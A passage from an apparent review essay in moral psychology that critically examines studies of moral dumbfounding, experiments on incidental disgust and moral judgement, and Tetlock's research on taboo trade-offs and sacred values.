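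Participants in these experiments didn't have to defend their judgements, so the experiments don't measure dumbfounding. The results suggest a reason that dumbfounded people might have had but failed to put into words. That reason is incomplete. Stanley and colleagues observe that a sober person driving to the grocery store also puts others at risk, and nobody condemns her. Someone who objects to the cousins because of the risk would have to explain why this risk is unacceptable when so many others are accepted, a question Stanley and colleagues leave to philosophers.

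### Whether people judge by the reasons they endorse

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), accept that people will endorse a reason when a researcher offers them one, but deny that this shows why they made the judgement. In their example, John suggests a swim, and Pat says no because changing, washing and drying are too much effort. John then remembers that the place will be crowded because of a surfing competition, and Pat replies, "Yeah exactly!" Pat has endorsed a good reason for not going, but he had already decided not to go because of the effort.

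They also object to the interviews that reduced Royzman and colleagues' count of dumbfounded people from four to one. The interviewer pointed out the students' inconsistencies and invited them to revise their answers, and two of them did. This shows that social pressure can make dumbfounding disappear, whereas Royzman and colleagues had claimed that it produces dumbfounding. Without the interviews, the count is four in 53, which does differ significantly from zero. One of the four should be excluded either way, though, because he had never personally condemned the siblings.

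McHugh and colleagues propose three tests for whether a principle was really a person's reason. She has to state it herself, in a text box that appears between the story and the questions about whether she believes the act did no harm. She has to endorse it when she answers the questions Royzman and colleagues used. If the principle concerns harm, she also has to apply it consistently to other cases. The researchers checked this by asking how wrong it is for two people to do something that might have harmful consequences for either of them, and whether boxing and contact sports such as rugby are wrong.

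McHugh and colleagues ran the story of Julie and Mark in three online surveys, leaving the questions about other cases out of the first. Participants read counter-arguments and then answered the multiple-choice question from the earlier computer studies. The researchers counted only "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" as dumbfounding. As a concession to Royzman and colleagues, they treated "it's just wrong" as stating a norm.

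The table shows how many dumbfounded people remain after the researchers exclude everyone who had a reason by a given standard. The figures in brackets show how many participants of all opinions remain.

| Participants | Dumbfounded, with nobody excluded | After excluding people who endorsed a principle | After excluding only people who also stated it | After adding the test of other cases for harm |
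|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 | 0 (of 14) | 8 (of 52) | not used |
| 111 | 21 | 2 (of 20) | 9 (of 61) | 10 (of 73) |
| 502 | 88 | 9 (of 84) | 52 (of 294) | 69 (of 345) |

Of the 111 people in the survey, only one passed all three tests for the principle about harm. McHugh and colleagues conclude that people probably do not base their judgements on such a principle.

That conclusion depends on a very broad version of the principle, which condemns any activity in which two people might come to harm, and hardly anyone believes that. Someone who thinks sex will ruin the siblings' relationship can consistently accept the risk of injury in rugby, because they may care about the kind of harm, how likely it is and what people gain by risking it. McHugh and colleagues allow that people may hold narrower principles about particular harms. If so, the answers to the sports questions are weak evidence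 of why anyone condemned Julie and Mark, and the column that excludes them gives the better estimate of how many people were dumbfounded, between 7% and 10% of everyone who took part.

McHugh and colleagues' most convincing evidence comes from people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour. In the three surveys, 12 of 22, 20 of 36 and 66 of 125 of these people endorsed a principle that ought to have led them to condemn it. Endorsement alone is plainly an inadequate test, because by that test these people had a reason for a judgement they never made. When the researchers also required people to have stated the principle, the numbers fell to 1, 3 and 7.

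The large numbers confirm that people can expect harm without condemning the act, as the responses of the 17 approving students had already suggested. They don't show that harm was irrelevant to those who did condemn it. Many people believe that smoking harms smokers and don't think it immoral, but someone who does may well think so because of the harm. The fall to one, three and seven is even less surprising, because the text box asked people to explain their own judgement, and someone who has just approved of an act will rarely give reasons why it is wrong.

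Requiring people to state a reason also assumes an answer to the main question of whether they have one, since a person may have a reason she can't put into words. Many survey respondents will type one reason and stop, even if they have three.

Under the strictest definition of dumbfounding, the two sides' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. When McHugh and colleagues exclude everyone who merely endorsed a principle, as Royzman and colleagues did, 11 of 723 people across the three surveys count as dumbfounded, or 1.5%, compared with the earlier 1.9%. These larger surveys support Royzman and colleagues' description of dumbfounding on this definition as extraordinarily rare, especially since a few careless clicks could account for the 11 people.

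The surveys weaken the claim that people look dumbfounded only because an interviewer is pressing them. No interviewer was present, and 18% to 19% still said they couldn't think of a reason. The wording may still have put some pressure on respondents, however, because the question asked how there could be anything wrong with behaviour that had harmed nobody. A cooperative reader could take that as a request to leave harm out of the answer.

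### What counts as having a reason

Suppose a woman condemns the siblings, types "because it's disgusting" into the text box, and then chooses "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Asked directly, she says she can't believe that their relationship will survive. Researchers could agree on all of these answers and still interpret them differently. Royzman and colleagues would say she has a reason, because she believes something that would justify her verdict. McHugh and colleagues would count her as dumbfounded, because she did not offer that belief herself. Haidt would suspect that her revulsion came first and made her expect the harm.

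A similar disagreement has arisen over fieldwork in Madagascar. Astuti and Bloch report that Malagasy people regard the consequences of incest as catastrophic but cannot explain how incest causes them, and they call these people dumbfounded. *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar* questions their use of the idea. On the test that Royzman and colleagues use, anyone who expects a catastrophe has an excellent reason to condemn its cause. Most people who avoid asbestos couldn't explain how it causes cancer, but they still have a reason to avoid it. Other people have worked out that explanation, however, so the comparison shows only that the Malagasy have a reason, not whether it is a good one.

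The two sides also still disagree over whether "incest is wrong" is a reason. McHugh and colleagues argue that someone who says this has only described her intuition and still needs to give a reason for it. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* proposes that people learn to condemn taboo acts without discussing them, which would explain how they could hold the norm without having a reason for it. But many people can give a reason for the norm when asked. In the 53-student study, those who held that breaking a norm is wrong even without harm had to say why, and 71% of their explanations appealed to bad consequences in general. They seemed to think of the norm as a rule that does good overall, even if a particular breach does no harm.

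Whether disgust itself can be a reason is harder to settle. The interviewer in the original study told participants that an act is not wrong just because it is disgusting. Yet Haidt's later theory treats purity as one of the foundations of morality, and his questionnaire measures it partly by asking whether people should avoid disgusting acts even if nobody is harmed. Royzman and colleagues point out that someone who sincerely says yes has a reason by Haidt's own later standard, and that the interviewer had told participants this reason didn't count. Henderson's master's thesis, *Impact of Religiosity on Moral Dumbfounding* (2024), raises the same difficulty about religious participants. Researchers in past studies prepared answers to arguments about harm and justice, but religious people may also appeal to respect and purity, so they might have more to say than the researchers allowed for.

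According to the blog Exploring the Problem Space, Gray and Pratt argued in 2025 that "harmless wrongs do not exist", because people who condemn Julie and Mark see harm in the act whatever the story says. They hold that people see this harm immediately and intuitively, rather than adding it later to defend a verdict. If so, Royzman and colleagues are right that people believe the act is harmful, and Haidt is right that they don't reach their judgement by conscious reasoning.

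Researchers could change these beliefs to test whether they affect the verdict. Stanley and colleagues drew attention to possible harms, and the verdicts became slightly harsher. It would be more telling to do the opposite and convince people who condemn the siblings that the act will never cause harm, then ask them again. That will be difficult, because when Royzman and colleagues tried it in their interviews, none of the 21 students believed them.

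## Experiments on whether disgust causes moral judgement

Haidt could say that his theory predicts this stubbornness, since he thinks people judge the act wrong because of a flash of revulsion rather than a belief about harm. In its popular form, the theory is that disgust drives moral judgement.

That can mean several things. Avramova and Inbar, in *Emotion and moral judgment*, distinguish three increasingly strong claims about emotions in general, and Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, make a similar division for disgust:

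- **Disgust accompanies condemnation.** People who judge an act wrong also feel disgusted by it.
- **Disgust makes condemnation harsher.** People who already disapprove of an act disapprove more strongly if they feel disgusted.
- **Disgust alone turns a neutral act into a wrong one.** People who feel disgusted condemn something they would otherwise not have minded.

Even Kohlberg could accept the first claim, since the disgust might follow from the verdict. Only the other two make disgust a cause.

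Researchers can't test whether disgust causes moral judgement by asking people how disgusting they find incest, because whatever makes incest disgusting to them may also be what makes it seem wrong. Instead, they have mostly studied incidental disgust, which is disgust caused by something unrelated to the act being judged, such as a bad smell in the room. Disgust suits these experiments better than anger does, because angry people usually already think somebody has done wrong, whereas rotting meat disgusts people without anyone being to blame.

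### Hypnosis, a bad smell and a bitter drink

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotised 64 highly suggestible people and told them to feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read a particular word, and then to forget the instruction. The word was "take" for half the participants and "often" for the rest. The participants then read six stories about people such as a shoplifter, a corrupt congressman, and second cousins who have a sexual relationship. Each story had a version for each word, so the congressman either "will take bribes" or "is often bribed". The researchers analysed only the answers of the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the acts' wrongness at 73.9 on average when their word appeared and 64.7 when it did not.

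Only two of the six stories showed a significant effect when analysed individually. The word raised the rating for the cousins from 43 to 68 but made no difference to the rating for a man who eats his dead dog. In a second experiment, with 63 people in the analysis, the ratings were closer, at 73.4 with the word and 69.6 without it, and the difference was significant on one statistical test but not on another.

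The second experiment also tested the third claim, with a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, "tries to take" or "often picks" discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. Wheatley and Haidt expected people to override their disgust, but Dan's average wrongness rating rose from 2.7 to 14.0. One participant wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something", and another didn't know why it was wrong but insisted that it was. These two participants are better candidates for strict dumbfounding than most people who condemn Julie and Mark, because Dan has given nobody a reason to condemn him. But 14 is near the bottom of the scale, and an average doesn't show how many people condemned him. Wheatley and Haidt also acknowledge that they didn't test other unpleasant feelings, such as a headache, which might have had the same effect.

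In *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008), Schnall, Haidt and colleagues caused disgust by more ordinary means. Their participants judged various offences in a room that smelled of "fart spray", at a filthy desk, after writing about a disgusting experience, or after watching a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a drug addict searches a foul public toilet for his drugs. People exposed to the spray judged more harshly than people in a room with no smell. In the other three experiments, disgust led to harsher judgements only among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

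Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave 57 people Swedish Bitters (a herbal digestive aid), fruit punch or water, and told them the study was about how arm movements affect thinking. They judged the six stories from Wheatley and Haidt's first experiment, and those who drank the bitters were much harsher than the others.

The table compares these experiments using effect sizes that Landy and Goodwin calculated. The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

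| Source of disgust | Claim tested | People | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnosis, first experiment | Harsher condemnation | 45 | 0.53 |
| Hypnosis, second experiment | Harsher condemnation | 63 | 0.25 |
| Hypnosis, story about Dan | Neutral act becomes wrong | 63 | 0.81 |
| Fart spray | Harsher condemnation | 120 | 0.75 |
| Filthy desk | Harsher condemnation | 43 | 0.13 |
| Disgusting memory | Harsher condemnation | 69 | 0.04 |
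| Film scene | Harsher condemnation | 133 | 0.27 |
| Bitter drink | Harsher condemnation | 54 | 1.16 |

Schnall's team also ran a pilot study in which people put their arms into a disgusting goo, but this had no effect on their judgements. The team suggested that participants discounted their disgust because the goo was so obviously its source. Landy and Goodwin object that this reasoning could be used to explain away almost any failed experiment, unless researchers specify in advance how much disgust is too much.

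### Fifty experiments together

Landy and Goodwin searched for all published and unpublished experiments on incidental disgust and moral judgement, and found 50 that tested whether disgust makes condemnation harsher. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a person in a smelly room would judge an act more harshly than a person judging the same act in a clean room about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the smell had no effect.

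Even this average may be too high, because experiments that find an effect are easier to publish. The published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03. Among the published experiments, small ones also tended to report larger effects than big ones, as happens when small experiments with weak results go unpublished. Landy and Goodwin corrected for this with trim-and-fill, a procedure that estimates how many experiments are missing and adds substitutes for them. Adding ten substitutes lowered the published average from 0.17 to −0.01. They used a version that generally makes larger corrections than the alternative, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the unpublished experiments, which no journal had selected for their results, also point to an effect close to zero.

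Disgusting tastes and smells seemed to have a stronger effect, averaging 0.37. Schnall and her co-authors argued in a reply that taste and smell might be especially powerful. However, this average depends heavily on two experiments, the bitter drink and the fart spray. The other four in this group that tested whether disgust made condemnation harsher had effects between −0.18 and 0.11. The largest of the four, with 323 people, found the −0.18 effect, though it only asked people to imagine swallowing something disgusting.

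If disgust works as a moral alarm, it should most strongly affect judgements of offences against bodily or sexual purity, such as incest. Landy and Goodwin found nearly the same effect for purity offences (0.10) as for others (0.11).

The third claim has slightly more support. In 13 experiments on neutral acts, disgust raised condemnation by an average of 0.21. Unrelated disgust may influence people more when they have no other basis for an opinion. The effect was again larger in published experiments (0.33) than in unpublished ones (0.14), but with so few experiments the difference could be due to chance. Landy and Goodwin consider the evidence preliminary.

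Landy and Goodwin also doubt that these experiments isolate disgust. Someone who has to work at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it, and someone who watches the *Trainspotting* scene may disapprove of the addict. If that disapproval carries over into the next judgement, the experiment will seem to show an effect of disgust. They therefore treat the effect size of 0.11 as an upper limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, an experiment comparing two groups would need about 2,600 people. The four experiments by Schnall's team each had between 43 and 133 participants.

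### Repeating the experiments with more people

Johnson, Wortman and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of disgust on moral judgments*, tested 1,412 people in two samples and found no sign that disgust made their judgements harsher. How much attention participants paid to their bodily sensations made no difference, though it had seemed to matter in the earlier experiments. Johnson and colleagues conclude only that their results do not support large effects, and even with samples this large they could easily have missed an effect of 0.11.

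The bitter drink experiment was an obvious one to repeat because it had shown such a large effect in such a small sample. In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020) combined 11 replications from universities in the United States and Europe, with 1,137 participants. The bitters clearly disgusted people, who rated them 5.8 for disgustingness on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.4 for water and about 2 for punch.

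| Comparison | Effect in the original experiment | Effect in the replications | 95% confidence interval for the replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitters against water | 1.12 | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.26 |
| Bitters against punch | 1.28 | −0.05 | −0.19 to 0.09 |

(These figures are Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* adjusted for small samples.)

One of the team's other analyses did find that people judged more harshly after bitters than after water, among participants who had not guessed the purpose of the study. Schnall's team would expect the difference to appear in this group, since people who know where their disgust comes from can discount it. These participants' ratings averaged 72.4 after bitters and 67.9 after water, but 72.2 after punch. Few people find fruit punch disgusting, so disgust is a poor explanation for the difference, and Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that any flavoured drink might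 have the same effect. They also found no evidence for the original report that conservatives are especially susceptible, although only 162 of their participants were conservative.

Other unpleasant experiences may affect moral judgement as much as disgust does. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) asked people to judge offences while holding a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. The people with a hand in ice water judged most harshly. In a second study, people with a hand in the imitation vomit recommended harsher punishment for purity offences than for other offences, while people with a hand in ice water did the opposite. That fits a special link between disgust and purity, but Landy and Goodwin found no such link across the larger set of experiments.

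Some researchers have replicated and extended the 2008 findings from Schnall's laboratory, as the laboratory writes on the University of Cambridge's page *Emotions and Morality*, but the largest replication attempts failed.

### Disgust at the act itself

Defenders of Haidt's theory can reply that disgust at a bad smell is a poor substitute for disgust at incest. People may be good at telling the two apart, so incidental disgust could have little effect on moral judgement even if disgust at the act itself has a large one. Landy and Goodwin accept that their results do not rule this out.

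Two studies measured people's disgust at an act and compared it with their beliefs about harm. Royzman, Leeman and Baron (2009) asked about someone who spits into a napkin at a dinner party. Whether people thought the act had a bad effect on anyone predicted their condemnation better than how disgusting they found it. Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011) used dilemmas in which a person has to commit incest to prevent a serious harm. They tested whether the stronger feeling decides, so that people who feel more disgust than sympathy say the person ought to refuse. People's answers depended less on the balance of these feelings than on which choice they thought would do less harm.

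In contrast, Stanley and colleagues found that disgust usually predicted condemnation better than perceived risk did. The studies used different acts and different questions about harm, so perhaps neither disgust nor harm is the better predictor in every case. Even if one predicts condemnation better, it need not cause it.

Other studies test whether easily disgusted people judge moral wrongs more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (*Specificity Versus Generality*, 2023) combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between general sensitivity to disgust and the severity of moral judgements. This result is much firmer than any from the experiments on smells and drinks, but it has several possible explanations. Landy and Goodwin point out that strict people may feel disgust more often because they notice other people's body odour and dog mess on the pavement. Political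 conservatism might also explain part of the correlation, since conservatives tend to be more sensitive to disgust and, in some circumstances, more punitive.

The correlation between sensitivity to disgust and moral judgement may not be specific to disgust. Landy and Piazza (2019), in *Reevaluating Moral Disgust*, found that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgements, and that sensitivity to disgust predicts evaluations unrelated to morality. Some people may simply react strongly to things and give more extreme ratings.

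### What people mean by "disgusted"

The first claim, that disgust accompanies condemnation, is harder to confirm than it looks. People constantly call immoral behaviour disgusting, but in everyday English the word can express anger as well as the queasy feeling that comes from vomit or rotten food. A woman who says she is disgusted by a charity director's embezzlement may be angry and still able to eat her lunch. Researchers who use a questionnaire to ask how "disgusted" someone feels can't tell which feeling the person means.

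The wording of the question matters too. In some studies, people report disgust mainly at purity offences, such as forbidden sexual acts or eating taboo food. Hutcherson and Gross (2011) found that people reported disgust at a wider range of offences, but according to Landy and Goodwin this may be because Hutcherson and Gross asked how "morally disgusted" people felt, which invites them to express disapproval.

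Researchers have therefore looked for signs of disgust that don't depend on the word "disgust". Jones and Fitness (2008) had people read about a moral offence and then fill in the gap in "REVOL_ING". These people were more likely to write "revolting" than "revolving". That could still reflect anger, but they were also more likely to choose a cleaning product as a gift, which suggests they felt something closer to physical disgust.

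Chapman and colleagues (2009) studied facial expressions in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Players who received unfair offers made the expression people make at a foul taste, and the expression predicted whether they would reject the offer. Royzman and Kurzban replied that people may make this face deliberately to show disapproval, without feeling disgusted, as someone might pretend to gag at a bad joke. Chapman and Anderson disputed this. Landy and Goodwin judge the evidence that moral violations elicit disgust to be growing but imperfect, and probably stronger for purity offences than for others.

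### How much of the popular claim survives

People probably do feel physical disgust at some of the acts they condemn, especially sexual and bodily ones, but the evidence does not support the claim that disgust drives moral judgement in general. Disgust from an unrelated source has little or no effect on how harshly people judge, and only weak evidence suggests that it can make an innocent act seem wrong. Disgust at the act itself may still affect how people judge it, but researchers have not separated this effect from that of people's beliefs about the act.

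Haidt's social intuitionist model could be right even if the popular claim is false because, as Landy and Goodwin note, the intuitions in it need not involve disgust. People might condemn Julie and Mark instantly because they recognise a forbidden act or expect harm, and feel disgusted as a result. So when someone calls an idea disgusting and gives no argument, disgust may not be the reason she rejects it.

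## Experiments on forbidden trade-offs, statistics and historical questions

She may be defending a sacred value instead. Tetlock and colleagues argue that people who hear a forbidden idea often think more like theologians, who want to keep what is sacred apart from everything else, than like scientists, who want to know what is true, or economists, who want the best bargain.

### From breach to cleansing

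The team's sacred value protection model describes how people react when they see someone violate a sacred value. For example, a hospital manager might tell his dinner guests that he has been calculating the dollar value of a child's life.

1. The guests come to believe that he has entertained a forbidden thought. He need not have acted on it.
2. They feel moral outrage at him. They also resent any guest who lets the remark pass, because a community expects its members to share the work of enforcing its rules.
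3. They feel contaminated, because they have now had the thought themselves. Tetlock and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Gilbert for the idea that people's first reaction to a proposition is to accept it. If so, even a guest who rejects the manager's idea at once has accepted it for an instant.
4. They turn to moral cleansing, perhaps with a donation to a children's charity. This reassures them that they are decent people, and it also shores up the rule that the manager weakened.

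The longer the manager seems to have thought about the sum, the angrier the guests should be, even if he decided that a child is priceless.

A simpler theory is that people avoid such trade-offs because they find it hard to compare a life with money. Fiske and Tetlock had already judged this theory incomplete, and people may overstate the difficulty. According to *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, research by Beattie in 1988 suggests that people who find it hard to compare a higher risk of cancer with a lower risk of osteoporosis often give consistent answers anyway.

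The two theories make different predictions. If the sum were merely hard, the manager's calculation might puzzle the guests, but they would have no reason to be angry and would think he was sensible to take his time.

### Things that money should not buy

For their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994. Ninety had views consistent enough to classify: 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 Marxist socialists and 12 libertarians. The students judged five routine purchases, such as food and a lawyer's services, and nine that the researchers expected to be taboo. The nine included human organs, votes, adoption rights for orphans, and a substitute to serve one's prison sentence.

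The researchers measured outrage by combining several ratings. Students said how angry each deal made them, whether someone who would permit it was cruel or crazy, and whether they would feel insulted merely by being asked for their opinion of it. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the routine ones.

The taboo deals hardly bothered the libertarians. Pricing a kidney is presumably as hard for a libertarian as for anyone else, so their calm suggests that the other participants' anger came from their values rather than the difficulty of setting a price. However, there were only 12 libertarians. They also expressed outrage in their written comments, but mostly at busybodies who invent harms to third parties to justify new regulations.

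To measure moral cleansing, the researchers asked students how willing they were to campaign against a fictitious ballot proposition to legalise the buying and selling of adoption rights. Half the students answered before they judged the list of deals and half afterwards. Willingness averaged 4.35 among liberals who answered before and 5.68 among those who answered afterwards. For conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. The order made no difference to libertarians, who didn't mind the proposition, or to socialists, who were already keen to fight it.

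Tetlock and colleagues admit that this result has two possible explanations. Reading about the sale of babies may have made students feel dirty, or it may have convinced them that somebody was seriously trying to legalise it. If the second explanation is right, the students were responding to a threat and need not have felt contaminated, like someone who buys a better lock after hearing about a burglary on her street.

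### The hospital administrator

In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who manages a major hospital and must decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a new liver. In the taboo version, the transplant costs $1,000,000, which the hospital could spend on better equipment and salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic version, an equally sick six-year-old also needs a transplant, but only one liver is available.

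The researchers also varied how Robert decided. Some participants read that he found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others read that he found it very difficult and made it after much time and thought. Participants then learned what he chose. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. Higher numbers mean more outrage or a stronger wish to punish Robert, for example by removing him from his job or ending a friendship with him.

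| What Robert does | Outrage, quick decision | Outrage, long deliberation | Punishment, quick decision | Punishment, long deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo version: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 | 1.66 | 3.13 |
| Taboo version: keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 | 3.35 | 4.13 |
| Tragic version: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 | 3.29 | 1.92 |
| Tragic version: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 | 3.37 | 2.24 |

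In the first row, Robert does what nearly everyone wants and saves Johnny in both cases, but in one of them he thinks about it for a long time. The long thought more than doubles the outrage and nearly doubles the wish to punish him. When he has to choose between two boys, people think better of him for thinking longer, whichever boy he saves. They seem to take his hesitation as respect for the seriousness of the choice. The theory that trade-offs are merely difficult can explain why people approve of careful thought about the two boys, but not why they dislike it when the alternative is money.

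"Outrage" is too strong a word for the reaction to the Robert who hesitates and then saves Johnny, though. His score of 3.43 is still on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint, and close to the scores of the Robert who agonised over the two boys. He loses the warm approval given to the Robert who saves Johnny at once, but is still judged far more favourably than the Robert who kept the money.

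The penalty also has a simpler explanation than contamination. Participants who mark Robert down may be making a reasonable guess about his priorities. If he struggles to decide whether a boy's life is worth a million dollars, he might let the next boy die for two million. Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Moral character evaluation*, found that people spontaneously infer what someone facing a moral choice is thinking, and use those inferences to judge the person's character. They draw these inferences partly from circumstances, such as whether the situation demands a quick decision.

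Another possibility is that hesitation looks bad whenever the right answer seems obvious. For example, people would think less of a man who took a week to decide whether to return his neighbour's wallet. Most participants evidently thought that Robert should save Johnny rather than keep the money, but they had no strong preference between the boys. To distinguish this explanation from the model, researchers would need a taboo trade-off with no obvious answer.

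In the taboo version, participants were also more willing to volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation when Robert deliberated for a long time (an average of 5.33) than when he decided quickly (4.46). When he hesitated, they were about equally willing whether or not he saved Johnny. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that those who read about the rescue felt it had been a close call and that the decision might go the other way next time.

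The main result is unlikely to be due to chance, because deliberation had opposite effects on outrage in the two versions, and the difference was very large compared with the variation between individuals (F = 53.81). The volunteering result is much less secure (F = 5.00), and results of that strength often fail to replicate. Both results come from a single story, with fewer than 30 people reading each variant. There is no well-known preregistered direct replication of the hospital experiment, the kind of test in which the bitter drink result failed to replicate.

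### Raising a question only to examine it

The hospital experiment suggests that reaching the accepted answer to a forbidden question only partly protects a person from condemnation, and that treating the question carefully makes the condemnation worse. People who take up such questions often expect to be safe if they do both.

Suppose a philosopher writes a long book on whether parents may sell their children and concludes that they may not, while a colleague rejects the idea in one sentence. If readers treat the philosopher as participants treated Robert, they will think less of her than of her colleague, because every chapter is further evidence that she considered the question open. The usual signs of intellectual honesty, such as stating the other side's best case and admitting doubt, would count against her.

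According to the model, her readers would have their own reasons to keep the discussion short, because they would feel tainted by joining in and would risk disapproval from others for tolerating her. The first experiment asked students to rate someone who showed this kind of tolerance. A campus group had invited a speaker who favoured selling adoption rights, and an elected member of the student government then refused to oppose the group's funding. Students who were more outraged by the taboo deals also tended to judge this member more harshly, though the correlations were modest (about 0.3).

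If discussing a taboo idea harms a person's reputation this much, a shortage of published arguments against it is poor evidence that its opponents have none. They may see no benefit in being known as people who had to think about it.

None of the five experiments tested the philosopher's case directly. In the story, Robert had power over a boy who could have died because of Robert's doubts, while a philosopher who writes a book makes no such decision. People may also be less likely to think badly of someone for asking such questions when that is the person's job.

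### Race and the price of insurance

The next two experiments concerned forbidden statistics. A base rate is how common something is in a group, such as the share of houses in a town that catch fire each year. Psychologists had long treated ignoring base rates as a mistake in reasoning, but Tetlock and colleagues thought people sometimes do so on moral grounds.

In the third experiment, 199 undergraduates read about Dave Johnson, an insurance executive who is considering whether to sell home insurance in six towns. Every year fire or burglary damages 10% of the houses in three of the towns, and fewer than 1% in the other three. Some students also learned that the risky towns were 85% Black and the safe ones 85% White. Others read nothing about race, and in a version the researchers added later, the risky towns were 85% White. The researchers divided the students into racial liberals, moderates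 and conservatives based on their answers to earlier questions about race relations.

Liberals who read that the risky towns were mostly Black supported charging one price everywhere most strongly, averaging 6.6 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 4.9 for the next highest group. Liberals were more willing to accept higher premiums in the risky towns when they were mostly White. Conservatives gave similar answers in both cases, so they showed no sign of using the statistics as an excuse to overcharge Black homeowners.

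The liberals were no more likely than other students to dispute the statistics or to argue that equal prices would be good business. Instead, they agreed that the company should not use the figures even if they were true, and should not charge different prices even if it would earn more. This suggests that people can reject a use of a fact on moral grounds without persuading themselves that the fact is false. However, the students only rated statements that the researchers had written, so nobody knows how many could have produced the argument themselves.

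In the fourth experiment, 330 people played insurance agents in Columbus, Ohio. They had to quote a price to a homeowner in a neighbourhood where the yearly chance of fire damage was 1 in 100. The company's accountants advised charging $1,000 there and $100 in the safest neighbourhoods, but agents could also charge everyone the same price, which would need to be $430. Some participants then learned that the risky neighbourhoods were 70% Black and the safest ones were 10% Black, and could change their price.

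| Racial attitudes | People who could revise | People who lowered their price |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 52 | 27 |
| Moderate | 40 | 9 |
| Conservative | 48 | 2 |

On average, liberals cut their price by $190 and everyone else cut theirs by $22. Another 11 people raised their price after they learned who lived in the risky zone, and nine of them were conservatives.

The researchers also asked about plans to attend events such as an African American art show and interest in a rally for racial equality. Liberals who had learned the neighbourhoods' racial make-up scored 13.8 out of 18 on these two questions combined, and liberals who had not scored 10.6. This was the largest cleansing effect in the first four experiments. Unlike the people who read about Robert, these participants had done something they might regret.

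But the 10.6 comes from people who had read nothing about race. Any reminder of racial inequality might make liberals keener on a rally for racial equality, whether or not they felt guilty about a premium. A third question, about helping to look for a missing student, avoids this problem because it has nothing to do with race. Liberals who had learned about the neighbourhoods were again the most willing to help, but only slightly, at 6.6 compared with 6.2 for the next highest group.

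Even this small difference fits poorly with the model, which predicts that people will repair the particular value someone has damaged. It fits better with a rival account, the psychologist Claude Steele's self-affirmation theory, in which people who feel bad about themselves can recover by doing almost anything admirable. Tetlock and colleagues reply that participants may have seen the art show, the rally and the search as similar ways to help build a caring society.

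People who had already corrected their price were just as eager to reaffirm the value as people who had not yet had the chance. If moral cleansing removes a feeling of contamination, the first correction should have removed some of it and left them less eager. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people use several defences when a violation is serious enough and the defences take little effort, as when participants only had to say they would attend a rally.

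### What if Joseph had not believed the angel?

The fifth experiment used counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Historians discuss them freely, and few people would object to the claim that the Nazi regime would not have existed if Hitler had died in the First World War. Tetlock and colleagues expected devout Christians to react differently to counterfactuals implying that chance could have changed the life of Jesus.

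Some of the 225 undergraduates judged claims about the Bible. One was that if Joseph had not believed the angel's message about Mary's pregnancy, Jesus would have grown up without a father and developed a very different personality. Another was that if Pilate had refused to order the crucifixion, Jesus would not have died on the cross. These students also rated a book author who endorsed such claims. The remaining students judged similar claims about ordinary people, such as that a typical adult whose father left early would have had a different personality if the father had stayed.

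The researchers sorted students into three groups by how much they agreed with religious statements, for example that Christ is the Son of God. The most fundamentalist group resisted the biblical claims most strongly, scoring 7.4 out of 9, compared with 5.4 for the middle group. The most fundamentalist group's outrage averaged 5.40, compared with 3.31 among equally fundamentalist students who read about ordinary people. Fundamentalism was unrelated to how students judged the claims about ordinary people, so these students had no general objection to asking "what if".

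Their beliefs may be enough to explain their resistance. Someone who believes that God planned the crucifixion has a good reason to deny that Pilate could easily have prevented it. One student argued that God had foreseen and ruled out such accidents. But disagreement alone doesn't explain the anger, because readers who think an author is wrong about Napoleon seldom want to avoid the author.

The fundamentalists also reported the most disgust, including queasiness and a bad taste in the mouth. These ratings were closely correlated with their wish to shun the author, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they felt disgust or were expressing disapproval in strong terms.

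Fundamentalists who had read the biblical claims were the most likely to say they would give more support to religious causes in the coming year. Tetlock and colleagues count this as moral cleansing, but this evidence has the same weakness as the question about the rally. The comparison group had read nothing about Jesus, and a devout student might plan to go to church more often after reading any passage from the Gospels. A group that read an inoffensive passage about Jesus would have made a better comparison.

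### Protected values and rules about actions

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, offer a different explanation of why people refuse trade-offs. They propose that a protected value comes from a rule about actions, such as "do not destroy a species", and not from a judgement about results. A person who follows such a rule cares about her own part in a transaction as well as about its consequences. They derived several further properties from this idea:

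- Insensitivity to quantity: causing one extinction seems as wrong as causing several.
- Agent relativity: it matters who does the act, so people feel a special duty to avoid taking part themselves.
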